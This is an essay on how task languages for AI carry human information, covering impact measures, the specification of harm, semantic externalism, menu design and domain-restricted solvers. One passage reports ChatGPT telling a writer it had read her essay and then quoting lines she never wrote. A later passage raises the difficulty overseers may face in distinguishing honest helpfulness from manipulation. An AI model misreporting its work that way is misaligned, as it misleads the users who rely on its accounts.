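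Attainable utility preservation uses reward functions instead of reachable states, penalising the robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that this worked in small simulated worlds even when the other goals were randomly generated. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that one random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds. Smashing an object limits what a robot can achieve under many goals, often including the goal its designers should have given it.

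These results are the best evidence against the view, since nobody gave the robots a list of valuable things. Some human information did get in by other routes. For each penalty in each of their small worlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Choosing one of eight values conveys only three bits at most. The designers also chose to put vases and sushi in the worlds rather than dust and air currents, and the information in that choice is harder to measure.

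The formula also gives 0.5 if the object on the floor is a dead twig. Krakovna and colleagues concede that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights learned from human feedback. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna went further and said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. A measure that ignores what people care about has to treat two equally large physical changes alike, even if one is a catastrophe and the other goes unnoticed. It would therefore forbid useful work if set strictly and permit some disasters if set leniently.

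The result also depends on whose options the measure counts. Suppose a strong robot leaves a heavy crate in a corridor. The robot can move it back at any time, so it has lost no options, but someone in a wheelchair can't get past. *Be Considerate* (2021) draws this distinction between an agent's own abilities and its effects on others, and proposes that agents take the others into account. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines a side-effect penalty with a model of other agents' minds, which a domain-restricted AI should not have. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions don't mention. Whether those deaths count as a side effect worth avoiding depends on whether animals matter, which can't be determined by counting reachable states.

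Later work on attainable utility has the same gap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method gave designers no principled way to set the strength of the penalty. Its own method adjusts the strength during use to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur, but someone has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

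Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to show that no specification can capture harm completely. The argument compares two quantities from information theory. H(O), the entropy of the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, is the average number of bits needed to learn whether a state is harmful. I(O;I), the mutual information between that classification and the specification, is how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem states that I(O;I) is always less than H(O) when harm is defined outside the specification.

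In the proof sketch, O contains information that the specification lacks, because O is external to the system. A perfect specification would determine O fully, so no specification is perfect.

The first step doesn't follow, because information theory guarantees only that I(O;I) can't exceed H(O), and the two can be equal. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result on a piece of paper. The coin is external to the paper and has an entropy of 1 bit, and the paper supplies that whole bit. To get a strict inequality, Young would have to show that something about harm in particular prevents anyone from writing it all down, and being external doesn't show this. For any finite set of cases with settled answers, a long enough table could record every answer.

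Young's proposed test has a similar weakness. If people label 1,000 medical triage cases with an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system supplies 0.4, the gap shows that this system is imperfect, but not that every system must be. Young also suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree, but that is a different quantity. If everyone labeled the same half of the cases harmful, there would be no disagreement, yet H(O) would be 1 bit.

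Young's point about ambiguity is better. Young defines "semantic entropy" as the spread of meanings that people attach to a word. If half of people count emotional distress as harm and half don't, the spread is 1 bit, and no single definition will match what everybody means. In the triage example, a machine can treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. "Minimise harm" could mean the smallest total harm or the smallest harm to the worst-off patient. More medical knowledge won't settle which meaning to use. A person can choose one, and could write that choice down in neutral terms. The example therefore supports the claim that "harm" needs a human standard, but not the claim that the standard can't be specified.

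Existing formal definitions of harm need the same kind of input. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called attempts to explain the nature of harm "a mess", and tries to do better with causal models. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two families of definitions. In one, a decision harms someone if it causes them harm, and in the other, if they would otherwise have been better off. To write such a definition as a formula, the paper assumes a variable that records whether an outcome is good, and compares the decision with a baseline. The formula can then be used to calculate expected harm, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are good.

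Some safety measures work without closing these gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with read-only access to a database can't modify it directly. That restriction doesn't require a definition of harm, although the system's answers could still mislead someone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that nobody can list every unacceptable behaviour and proposes blocking an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the safety specification. This doesn't require a single correct meaning of "harm", but a machine would have to know which interpretations people would find plausible. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to making a specification permanent rather than to writing one.

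### Learning the word instead of defining it

Children learn "dangerous" without a definition, and a machine might do the same. Developers of language models already rely on models learning words this way. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a way to train a chatbot with feedback from another AI, includes instructions to choose the less harmful of two responses. None of these instructions defines "harmful" in neutral terms. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

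An instruction this short works only because the model giving the feedback was trained on a large amount of human writing. Most of the standard comes from that training rather than from the words of the instruction, so in a task language built this way the human information would be in the interpretation and not in the vocabulary. Such a model doesn't test McDowell's argument either, because his outsider has only neutral descriptions to go on, whereas the model was trained on many examples of people praising, blaming and warning each other.

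People's judgements can be consistent enough to learn from. *SEAM* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is done for. Two annotators, working blind, checked a sample of 36 of its rules. In 144 judgements of harmful tasks, they never chose to carry out the task as asked. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead asked 230 people to compare plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused, and told them there was no single correct answer. A machine that learned from either group could receive every case described in neutral terms and still get the human information from the labels.

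## The view that task words get their meaning from human practice

A model that learns "harmful" from people's labels takes its standard from the people who use the word. According to semantic externalism, even plain words such as "water" and "elm" get their meaning partly from the speaker's surroundings and community, not only from what is in the speaker's head. If externalists are right, a definition stored in a machine does not by itself determine what the words in a task refer to.

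### Twin Earth, elms and arthritis

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and taps. People there call the liquid "water", and it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs and sensations. Yet Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word applied to H₂O and the double's applied to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been using the word for.

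In another example, Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of both as common trees that lose their leaves. But when he said "elm" he still meant elms, and if he had called a beech an elm he would have been wrong. He relied on people who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people use a word, but only some know how to check what it applies to.

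The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts with a case in which a man's thoughts depend on how other people use a word. A man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community where the only difference is that doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the man has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he tells his doctor may be true.

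### What settles "gold", "arthritis" and "clean"

How much a word's meaning depends on the world, on experts or on everyday practice varies from word to word. One test of this difference is whether a whole community could misapply the word without knowing it.

A machine could identify gold without relying on how people use the word "gold". Putnam imagined a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' time could have distinguished from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold and been mistaken, because its hidden structure was different. A machine that recovers gold from scrap electronics can likewise test for gold atoms, and whether it has found gold doesn't depend on what jewellers would say.

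Even so, people have to decide which similarities count. On Putnam's account, two samples are the same liquid if they share the important physical properties, and he concedes that importance depends on interests. "Water" can mean the pure chemical or whatever is in Lake Michigan. A jeweller calls an 18-carat ring gold although a quarter of its weight is other metals, while a refiner would want those metals removed. The meaning of "bring me the gold" therefore still depends on a human choice, though only between a few standards.

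Experts have more authority over the word "arthritis". A patient can be wrong about what it covers, and a doctor can misdiagnose a particular knee. But doctors as a profession could hardly discover that they had been wrong to reserve the word for joints; they could only decide to use it differently. If they did, a machine that searches hospital records for arthritis patients would have to return different records, although nothing about the patients had changed.

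Human practice itself determines what counts as a "contract" or as "clean". A click on a web page can form a contract because courts came to treat it as one. Much of what lawyers know about contracts is how courts and traders behave. A floor that mechanics call clean would be filthy in an operating theatre. Microbiologists could count the bacteria on both floors, but they couldn't learn from the count how many a workshop floor may have and still be called clean.

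*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that if the meaning of words depends on how a community uses them, a technology that takes part in that use can change what they mean. If robots clean most floors for a decade, people may come to call a floor clean when it looks the way robots leave it. The meaning of "gold" could not change in this way, but many of BDDL's household predicates, such as `open`, are more like "clean".

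### Referring to an elm and finding one

The claim that a machine's words refer to things only because of a link to a human community is easily confused with the claim that the machine must model that community to use the words. A designer who wants an AI to know little about people can accept the first claim but not the second.

Even if task words get their meaning from human practice, it doesn't follow that a planner needs a model of that practice. Putnam referred to elms without being able to recognise one, and without a theory of how botanists do it. A planner could do the same with a problem file in which `elm_17` has to be moved from a nursery to a park. The symbol refers to a particular tree because a gardener labelled that tree, but the planner can schedule the lorry without any information about trees or gardeners.

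A symbol used like this resembles a library shelf mark. Anyone with access to the shelves can use the mark to find the book, but nobody can learn the book's contents from the mark alone. A task language could therefore depend on human practice for its meaning while giving the machine very little information about people. This is a serious problem for the argument from externalism that every task language must contain a picture of human interests.

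A machine still needs a model when it has to sort new cases. If Putnam had been told to fell the elms in an unfamiliar wood, he would have needed a botanist to identify them. He accepted that belonging to a community isn't enough for every use of a word. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not properly acquired the word "tiger". English speakers expect each other to know that tigers typically have stripes, but they don't expect each other to know much about elms. A machine that fells trees needs much more information than speakers expect each other to have.

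How much of that knowledge concerns people depends on the word. To find gold, a machine needs an instrument and some physics. To find arthritis, it needs the current medical definition and some anatomy, but no information about anyone's beliefs or preferences. There are three obvious ways to handle "clean". Someone can set a threshold, which will sometimes give the wrong answer in situations they didn't foresee. The machine can ask a person, which extends the division of linguistic labour to machines but saves little work if it asks about every stain. Or it can predict what people would accept, which requires a human model. So the claim that a machine must model people is most convincing when the machine has to apply practice-dependent words to new cases without help.

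### Whether a language model's words refer

The debate about reference in language models mostly concerns words that machines produce. The words of a task usually come from a user, and few philosophers doubt that users can refer to things. But the debate matters for task languages when a machine reports what it has done or passes part of a task to another machine.

Sceptics argue that a model trained only on text has had no contact with apples, so its word "apple" can't refer to them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with an externalist argument. They imagine ants whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is still about Peano, but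 the ants' trail is about nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model that learned from the same line could be in Luke's position. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community, and whether it would need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

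Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a language model would need such intentions and can't have them. They cite Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. They argue that because a model is trained to predict text, the most it could intend is to predict more text. If it produced "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing would determine whether "bat" meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

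One of their reasons is weak. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the word has. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, this is true only at the input. Later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This shows that the model can distinguish the two meanings, though not that it has intentions.

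In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if the system producing it has no mind or intentions. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told a writer that it had read her essay, then quoted lines she had never written. To call the quotations false, a reader must take the words in their ordinary sense. A meaningful sentence can still be false, so someone who relies on a robot's report that the kitchen is clean also needs the report to be true.

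Baggio and Murphy raise a more direct problem for task vocabularies in *On the referential capacity of language models*, where they argue that people refer to things but words do not. They accept that the externalist argument works for a narrow class of words, including names such as "Peano", but ask what thing in the world the history of "democracy" or "skilful" could lead back to. Suppose John and James are hunting each other, John athletically but not skilfully, and James skilfully but not athletically. If this is one event, they argue, it can't be both skilful and unskilful, so the words must depend on how people think about the event.

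An externalist could reply that the example contains two chases, each with its own qualities. That answers the puzzle about John and James, but it does not explain what the history of "skilful" leads back to. The same problem applies to "clean", because people have used it with many different standards.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, finds a similar gap even for the word "water". Every sample of H₂O in the word's history also contained oxygen, so that history, however long, can't explain by itself why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help either. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept an ordinary mixture of isotopes, but the same request can mean something different in an experiment where isotopes matter. Ostertag leaves open whether speakers' intentions could fill the gap.

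Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start from a fictional program, SmartCredit, that produces numbers instead of sentences. It gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank rejects her. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The program began as a general neural network, and engineers adjusted it until its scores matched those that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever explain the meaning of the score by its causal history, but think that philosophers have tied existing externalist theories too closely to human speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may apply to language models without modification.

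SmartCredit shows how closely the two claims about machines can be connected in practice. Its score is about credit because of a link to human assessors, which it could have without modelling them. But to score a new applicant as they would have, it had to learn regularities in their judgements, which amounts to a limited model of the assessors.

### Three objects and six interpretations

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply to the sceptics, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. "Prime number" is a plausible example, since nobody learns what it means by looking at one. If this were true of every word, a designer could define the words without relying on human practice, by writing enough axioms about how they relate to each other.

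Putnam's permutation argument is meant to show that axioms can't do this. He gave a version in the appendix to his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, which Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates with three words and five things. Three things are enough. Suppose a world contains only a cup, a table and a stone, with the cup on the table. The language has the predicates `cup`, `table` and `on`, and a designer writes these axioms:

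- Exactly one thing is a cup, exactly one thing is a table, and nothing is both.
- Every cup is on a table.
- Nothing except a cup is on anything.

Now replace the cup with the table, the table with the stone, and the stone with the cup, wherever they occur in the interpretation:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Interpretation after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| `cup` | The cup | The table |
| `table` | The table | The stone |
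| `on` | The cup, paired with the table | The table, paired with the stone |

All three axioms are still true. The real table isn't resting on the stone, but in standard logic any set of pairs counts as a relation. Further axioms would not rule out the swap, because it preserves the pattern of which predicates apply to which things, and the truth of every sentence in the language depends only on that pattern.

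Three objects can fill the three roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so even a complete list of the truths in this language would leave log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, undecided. Ten objects in ten distinct roles would give 3,628,800 possibilities, or about 22 bits. A planner with the goal that no cup is on a table could find a valid plan even though nothing in the file determines which object a robot should lift.

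Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that even measurements leave some interpretations open. He uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that if a theory in standard logic with a countable vocabulary is true of an uncountable collection, it is also true of a countable one, whose members can each be given a different whole number. Mathematicians can prove that the real numbers are uncountable, yet their axioms also have an interpretation with only countably many objects. Putnam shows that such an interpretation can agree with every measurement anyone could make. But this ambiguity concerns infinite sets, so it matters much less for a word like "cup".

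A common reply to the permutation argument is that words refer to whatever has the right causal connection to their use. If engineers connect `cup` to a camera that detects cups, then `cup` doesn't refer to the table, because the table doesn't trigger the detector. Putnam answered that a theory of causation is just more theory, and its words can be reinterpreted too. His critics respond that the causal connection itself determines what a word refers to, whether or not anyone describes it. This seems right for a machine, because reinterpreting a word doesn't change what triggers the detector.

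The philosopher David Lewis replied instead that some groupings are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones where possible. The pairing of table and stone would then be a poor candidate for the meaning of `on`. This reply works only if the world contains natural groupings, and it helps less with a word like "clean".

*Putnam's Paradox* objects that the model-theoretic argument works only if the reference of words like "water" is open from the start. If "water" already refers to water, and there are only finitely many water molecules, a theory that requires infinitely many is false, and no reinterpretation can make it true. The example of the cup and the stone has a similar problem, since nobody could describe the swap without using "cup" and "stone" in their ordinary senses. Putnam himself gave up the idea that truth is independent of what people could verify,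 and held that understanding a statement means knowing what would count as a proof of it.

For a task language, the causal reply is the most useful because an engineer can learn from it what to add: a causal connection between each word and the world. That connection need not involve a community of speakers. A detector for gold atoms can connect `gold` to the world, and it would keep working even if everyone forgot the word. An engineer can connect `clean` to a dirt sensor in the same way, but must still choose the reading at which a floor counts as clean, and the people who walk on it may disagree about that choice.

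## The view that menus and forms express the interests of whoever designs them

A manufacturer can define "clean" for a robot vacuum by giving it three buttons, for a quick, a normal and a deep clean. Users then don't have to describe a clean floor for the robot to interpret. A closed menu like this limits people to tasks that someone has already specified and tested, which makes it look like the safest kind of task language. It also reflects its designer's assumption that cleaning jobs differ mainly in thoroughness, so a parent who wants the robot to work quietly while a baby sleeps has no button for that.

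Some critics of interface design argue that menus and forms serve the people who design them. Researchers debated this at length in the 1990s over The Coordinator, an office messaging program that made its users label messages as requests, promises and so on.

### How The Coordinator worked

The program came out of work by Fernando Flores and the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who based it on speech act theory. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as marrying a couple or apologising, as well as describing things. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, treats requests and promises as the acts that hold an organisation together, and describes how the program tracked them. Suppose a manager needs a financial report before a meeting on Thursday:

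1. The manager chooses "Request" from a menu and fills in the recipient, a topic and a short heading. The program asks "What is your request?" and the manager types anything at all.
2. The program asks for three optional dates: when to reply by, when to finish by, and when to send a reminder.
3. The analyst who receives the request selects "Answer" and sees eight options. Promise, Counter-offer, Decline and Report-completion move the conversation on. Acknowledge, Interim-report, Free-form and Commit-to-commit (a promise to decide by a certain date) leave it where it is.
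4. If the analyst promises, the program supplies the text "I promise to do as you request", which the analyst can edit. "Decline" then disappears from the analyst's menu, though cancelling the promise is still possible.
5. When the analyst reports that the work is finished, the manager either declares it satisfactory, which closes the conversation, or rejects it, and the promise stands again.

The program used only the labels and dates to list each person's outstanding promises and unanswered requests. It did not interpret the typed text, so "Noon?" worked as a request between two people who often had lunch together.

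Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, call the distinction between requests and promises universal across times and cultures. They also report that the programmers adapting the software for Italy had to avoid the word for "request", because "Only the government requests. Other people 'invite.'" They would say that the underlying act is the same and only the wording differs, but they admit that the labels change what people can do. A sender can no longer leave it unclear whether a message is a request, and it becomes hard to suggest something just to see how a colleague reacts. The free-form option doesn't fully restore this freedom, because once "Request" is on the menu, a colleague can take a free-form message to mean that the sender isn't requesting anything.

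### Who defines the categories, and for whom

In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that building software on such categories brings "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who work in an organisation. She drew on a lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and their cars. Adults had categorised these young people as "teenagers" and had their own ideas about how teenagers behave. The young people called themselves "hotrodders" instead and decided among themselves who counted as one, which Sacks thought gave them some control over how other people saw them. In The Coordinator, by contrast, the designers supplied the categories and the staff had to use them to describe their own actions.

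Flores had written that "we" could design the coming changes in office work as improvements. Suchman asked who "we" were, and for whom organisational life would improve. She also noticed that the designers offered the program as a remedy for confusion, yet said it worked best where people were already clear about their authority. She concluded that the program was a tool for reproducing an existing social order.

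The menus support Suchman's argument better than her references to Michel Foucault's history of military discipline do. Winograd's 1987 paper mentions that someone might answer a request with "You can't order me to do that!", but his diagram of the conversation has no place for this reply. An employee could send it as a free-form message, but such messages don't advance the conversation, so the program would still list the request as waiting for an answer. "Decline" was available to everyone, but Flores and colleagues acknowledge that people need to know which requests they can refuse without suffering for it. Choosing that option can have much worse consequences for a junior clerk than for a director.

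### The shopkeeper's pocket

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had made a practical tool look sinister. He gave the example of his grandfather, who kept his small business's money in his pocket, putting in what customers paid and taking out what he spent. This stopped working as the business grew, because he and the tax authorities needed to know where the money had gone. In firms whose staff never meet, people can't rely on knowing each other personally, and if every office invented its own bookkeeping, nobody could compare their accounts. Winograd thought that explicit categories for requests and promises, like standard bookkeeping, made it possible to coordinate at a distance.

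He conceded to Suchman that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, since the technology had done much better with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that designers need to involve the people whose work they describe, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to people in a situation.

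The accounting analogy shows that strangers who do business together need some shared categories, but it does not show which ones. Ordinary accounts record wages as a cost and have no line for unpaid overtime, which suits an employer better than an employee. Two firms could settle their bills just as easily if both kept accounts with such a line. Suchman's question applies to the choice among the many lists of categories that would make coordination possible.

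### The missing study of users

The journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* (1994) then published twelve commentaries on the exchange, which Suchman discussed in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995). Richard Harper complained that she had missed the chance to study The Coordinator in use. She agreed that she hadn't studied it in use, but replied that what designers write about their products is also open to criticism. That is a fair defence of her reading of the designers' aims, but it can't establish that the program controlled anyone.

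Dave Randall doubted that categories have any political force of their own. He asked whether the damage done when missionaries banned native names came from the new names or from the ban. Suchman answered "Both", but admitted that she was undecided about how far an artefact's design shapes its use. Wanda Orlikowski argued that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that we can tell which only by empirically studying the categories, the setting and the people affected. Bill Curtis wanted to judge coordination software by its performance. Suchman objected that someone has to decide what counts as good performance, and people in the same organisation often want different things.

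The evidence about how people used these systems was mixed. Suchman's paper cites field reports in which people used some parts of The Coordinator and ignored others. Lecture slides by Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993), for *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*, state flatly that users disliked The Coordinator. Grinter's *Workflow Systems* (2000) describes three cases in which a similar kind of system supported its users' work. If people can ignore a menu, it can't discipline them much, so the field reports count against the strongest version of Suchman's claim.

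That reassurance depends on having people both fill in the form and read it. Winograd gave an example in 1987 from a Norwegian hospital ward, where a researcher noticed medicines missing from patients' cards. A nurse explained that one boy's medicines had been erased only because he had been in intensive care, and that the staff knew he would get them anyway. A machine that dispensed medicines from the card alone would not have given him any of them.

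### Assumptions that serve nobody

Not every gap in a menu reflects somebody's interests. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguish three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from the attitudes of designers, clients or society at large. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. For example, if a program for matching organs with patients can't fit everyone on one screen, the patients on the first screen have an advantage. Emergent bias appears after a system is in use, when knowledge or the users change but the system doesn't.

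Winograd's hospital paper describes how a menu can go out of date. A form lists diets, such as no-salt and diabetic, and staff choose one for each patient. Then doctors begin to prescribe low-cholesterol versions of the existing diets. If the form had six diets, it now needs twelve, and adding a high-potassium version of each would make twenty-four. The form's designer assumed that a diet is a single choice, but it is a combination of separate restrictions. The assumption benefited nobody, but a patient who needs an unlisted combination could still get the wrong meal.

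Suchman's argument best fits the category of preexisting bias. She worried that managers' concerns would pass as everyone's, and a designer can cause this unintentionally. But a missing option alone doesn't show whether the designer had an interest in leaving it out, lacked the space or failed to foresee the need. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias also requires unfairness, so a vacuum cleaner without a quiet mode is probably limited rather than biased.

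### How far a list changes what people choose

The options on a list can change the answers people give, even when they are free to give one that isn't listed. Survey researchers have tested this by asking the same question with and without a list. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who heard a list of five issues but could name another, 58% chose the economy and only 8% named something that wasn't on the list. Among those who had to answer in their own words, 35% said the economy and 43% gave an answer outside the five.

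Defaults, the options that apply when people do nothing, can have a large effect too. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up, although both groups were free to choose. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate the company had picked. The Coordinator's ready-made replies were somewhat like defaults. Winograd reports that users sent a surprising number of messages with only the text the program supplied, which he saw as a convenience.

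Researchers dispute how well such findings generalise. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of choice architecture, which means changing how options are presented without forbidding any of them. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and defaults did better than most other techniques. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments and leave out failures, and the average fell to 0.04. They found the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults.

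So there is no reliable general figure for how much a menu steers people. The criticism also applies less to closed menus, because choice architects leave every option open, whereas a closed menu removes the unlisted ones. No psychological effect is needed to explain why the parent didn't choose an option that had no button.

### A list of statuses for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have had to solve The Coordinator's problem again. In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass each other tasks. An agent can describe a task in ordinary language, but the protocol tracks its progress with a fixed list of statuses. In the 2025 specification, these are submitted, working, input-required, auth-required, completed, canceled, failed, rejected and unknown.

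Agent2Agent's list of task statuses has none for "the client has checked the work and accepts it". In The Coordinator, the person who made the request decided whether the job was done, whereas in Agent2Agent the agent that did the work marks it as completed. Nobody can then reopen the task, so a dissatisfied client has to start a new one. The engineers may simply have wanted every task to have a clear end, but a count of completed tasks will include those done badly. The omission is more convenient for companies that supply agents than for those that rely on them.

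A fixed list also does not determine how an AI will choose from it on someone's behalf. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 100 Americans and six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, completed 30 everyday tasks. One task was to buy a fruit basket from either a farmers' market or a chain store. Three-quarters of the people chose the farmers' market, which charged 11% more, while most of the models rarely did. Both groups had the same two options, so the difference came from whoever was choosing. Another task was to write a menu, by listing the gender options for a survey, and at least some models' answers again differed significantly from people's.

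### What a menu does achieve

A closed menu limits how much information each request conveys. Choosing one of The Coordinator's eight replies conveys at most 3 bits, and pressing one of three buttons on a robot vacuum cleaner conveys less than 2, so a single press reveals very little about the household. Designers who want to limit the information a machine gets about people can also read the entire menu before anyone uses it, which they can't do with everything a user might type.

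The designers of a menu make most of the decisions in advance. Before anyone uses a cleaning robot, they have already decided how long a deep clean lasts, how much noise is acceptable and which rooms should be cleaned. Those decisions are the same for every household that buys the robot, and users can't correct them from the menu.

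## The view that human purposes can stay outside the language

Some researchers hope that people can specify many valuable tasks purely in mathematics or physics, without telling the machine why they want them done. For example, someone can ask a computer for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The answer is 83 and 97, and anyone can check it by multiplying. The designers of a robot vacuum have to decide how much noise is acceptable, because people live in the rooms it cleans, but the factoring request requires no such decision.

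### One task, many reasons

People with opposite reasons can send a machine the same request. A spy might want to factor a very long number to read a bank's messages, and the bank's security staff might want to factor the same number to find out whether a spy could. Nothing in the request shows which of them sent it, and that information wouldn't help the machine do the job any better.

For a task like this, the vocabulary covers only numbers and multiplication, arithmetic fixes their meaning, and multiplying the factors checks the answer. The only human information is in the choice of request, since somebody wanted this number factorised and not another. As with the scrambled Sokoban puzzles, how much that choice reveals depends on the information the machine already has.

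The argument works for factorising because the reasons for the request don't affect what counts as success. They do when the parent of a sleeping baby and the owner of an empty flat both ask for a clean floor. So the view depends on how many worthwhile tasks are like factorising rather than cleaning.

### Solvers that know little about people

Keeping human purposes out of a task achieves little if the solver already knows all about people. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed a way to produce a solver without that knowledge. "MDL" stands for minimum description length. One AI would rewrite another to make it as small as possible without losing its ability to learn. This would remove languages, for instance, because a vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again. The resulting learner couldn't work out the words for itself, since nothing in pure reasoning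 favours an English dictionary over a Klingon one. Engineers would then teach each copy of the learner one speciality, such as aircraft design, and control what information it received.

Four years before Kumar and Garrabrant wrote about leaks, Drexler noted that tasks can carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He suggested starting every task from the same saved state, so that a solver couldn't accumulate clues.

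His appendix describes how users would talk to such a system. Suppose a customer wants a quiet fan for a bedroom. A "chat-and-sketch bot" uses information about the customer's language and preferences to discuss the request, and produces diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A second component turns these into what Drexler calls a "formal, essentially physical description" of the task, perhaps a minimum airflow, a maximum diameter and a limit of 25 decibels at one metre. Other components design the fan and test it in simulation. If the requirements are ambiguous or can't all be met, an explainer component reports this to the customer.

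The physical description doesn't mention the bedroom, but the scale engineers usually use for fan noise is weighted to human hearing, as the candela is weighted to human vision. So Drexler's design can keep the customer's purpose from the solver while still giving it data about human hearing.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a simpler proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it wasn't representing anything else. They would have to choose the problems carefully, because ordinary physics exercises often involve people, such as cyclists or passengers in lifts. Hubinger accepted that such a model would be useless for many valuable jobs that involve dealing with people.

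Scott Garrabrant later gave a moderate probability to the claim that a very capable system working only in a domain like physics would be significantly easier to align than one whose work involves modelling people. He reasoned that overseers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but could find it much harder to tell honest attempts to please people from manipulation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the claim with him, agreed that the choice of task matters a great deal. They also agreed that feedback can teach a system about people even when its task does not involve them. If trainers score only the finished design, the score can be almost independent of people, but if they also judge how the system reasoned, it will learn something about how they think.

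### What the statement of VP ≠ VNP contains

Mathematics should be the easiest case for the view. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The conjecture is about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant subtracts some of the products instead of adding them all, which gives ad − bc. The minus signs make the determinant far easier to compute. Naru News's *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) estimates that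 a 20 × 20 table takes roughly 160,000 steps for the determinant and 420 million for the permanent, using a standard formula.

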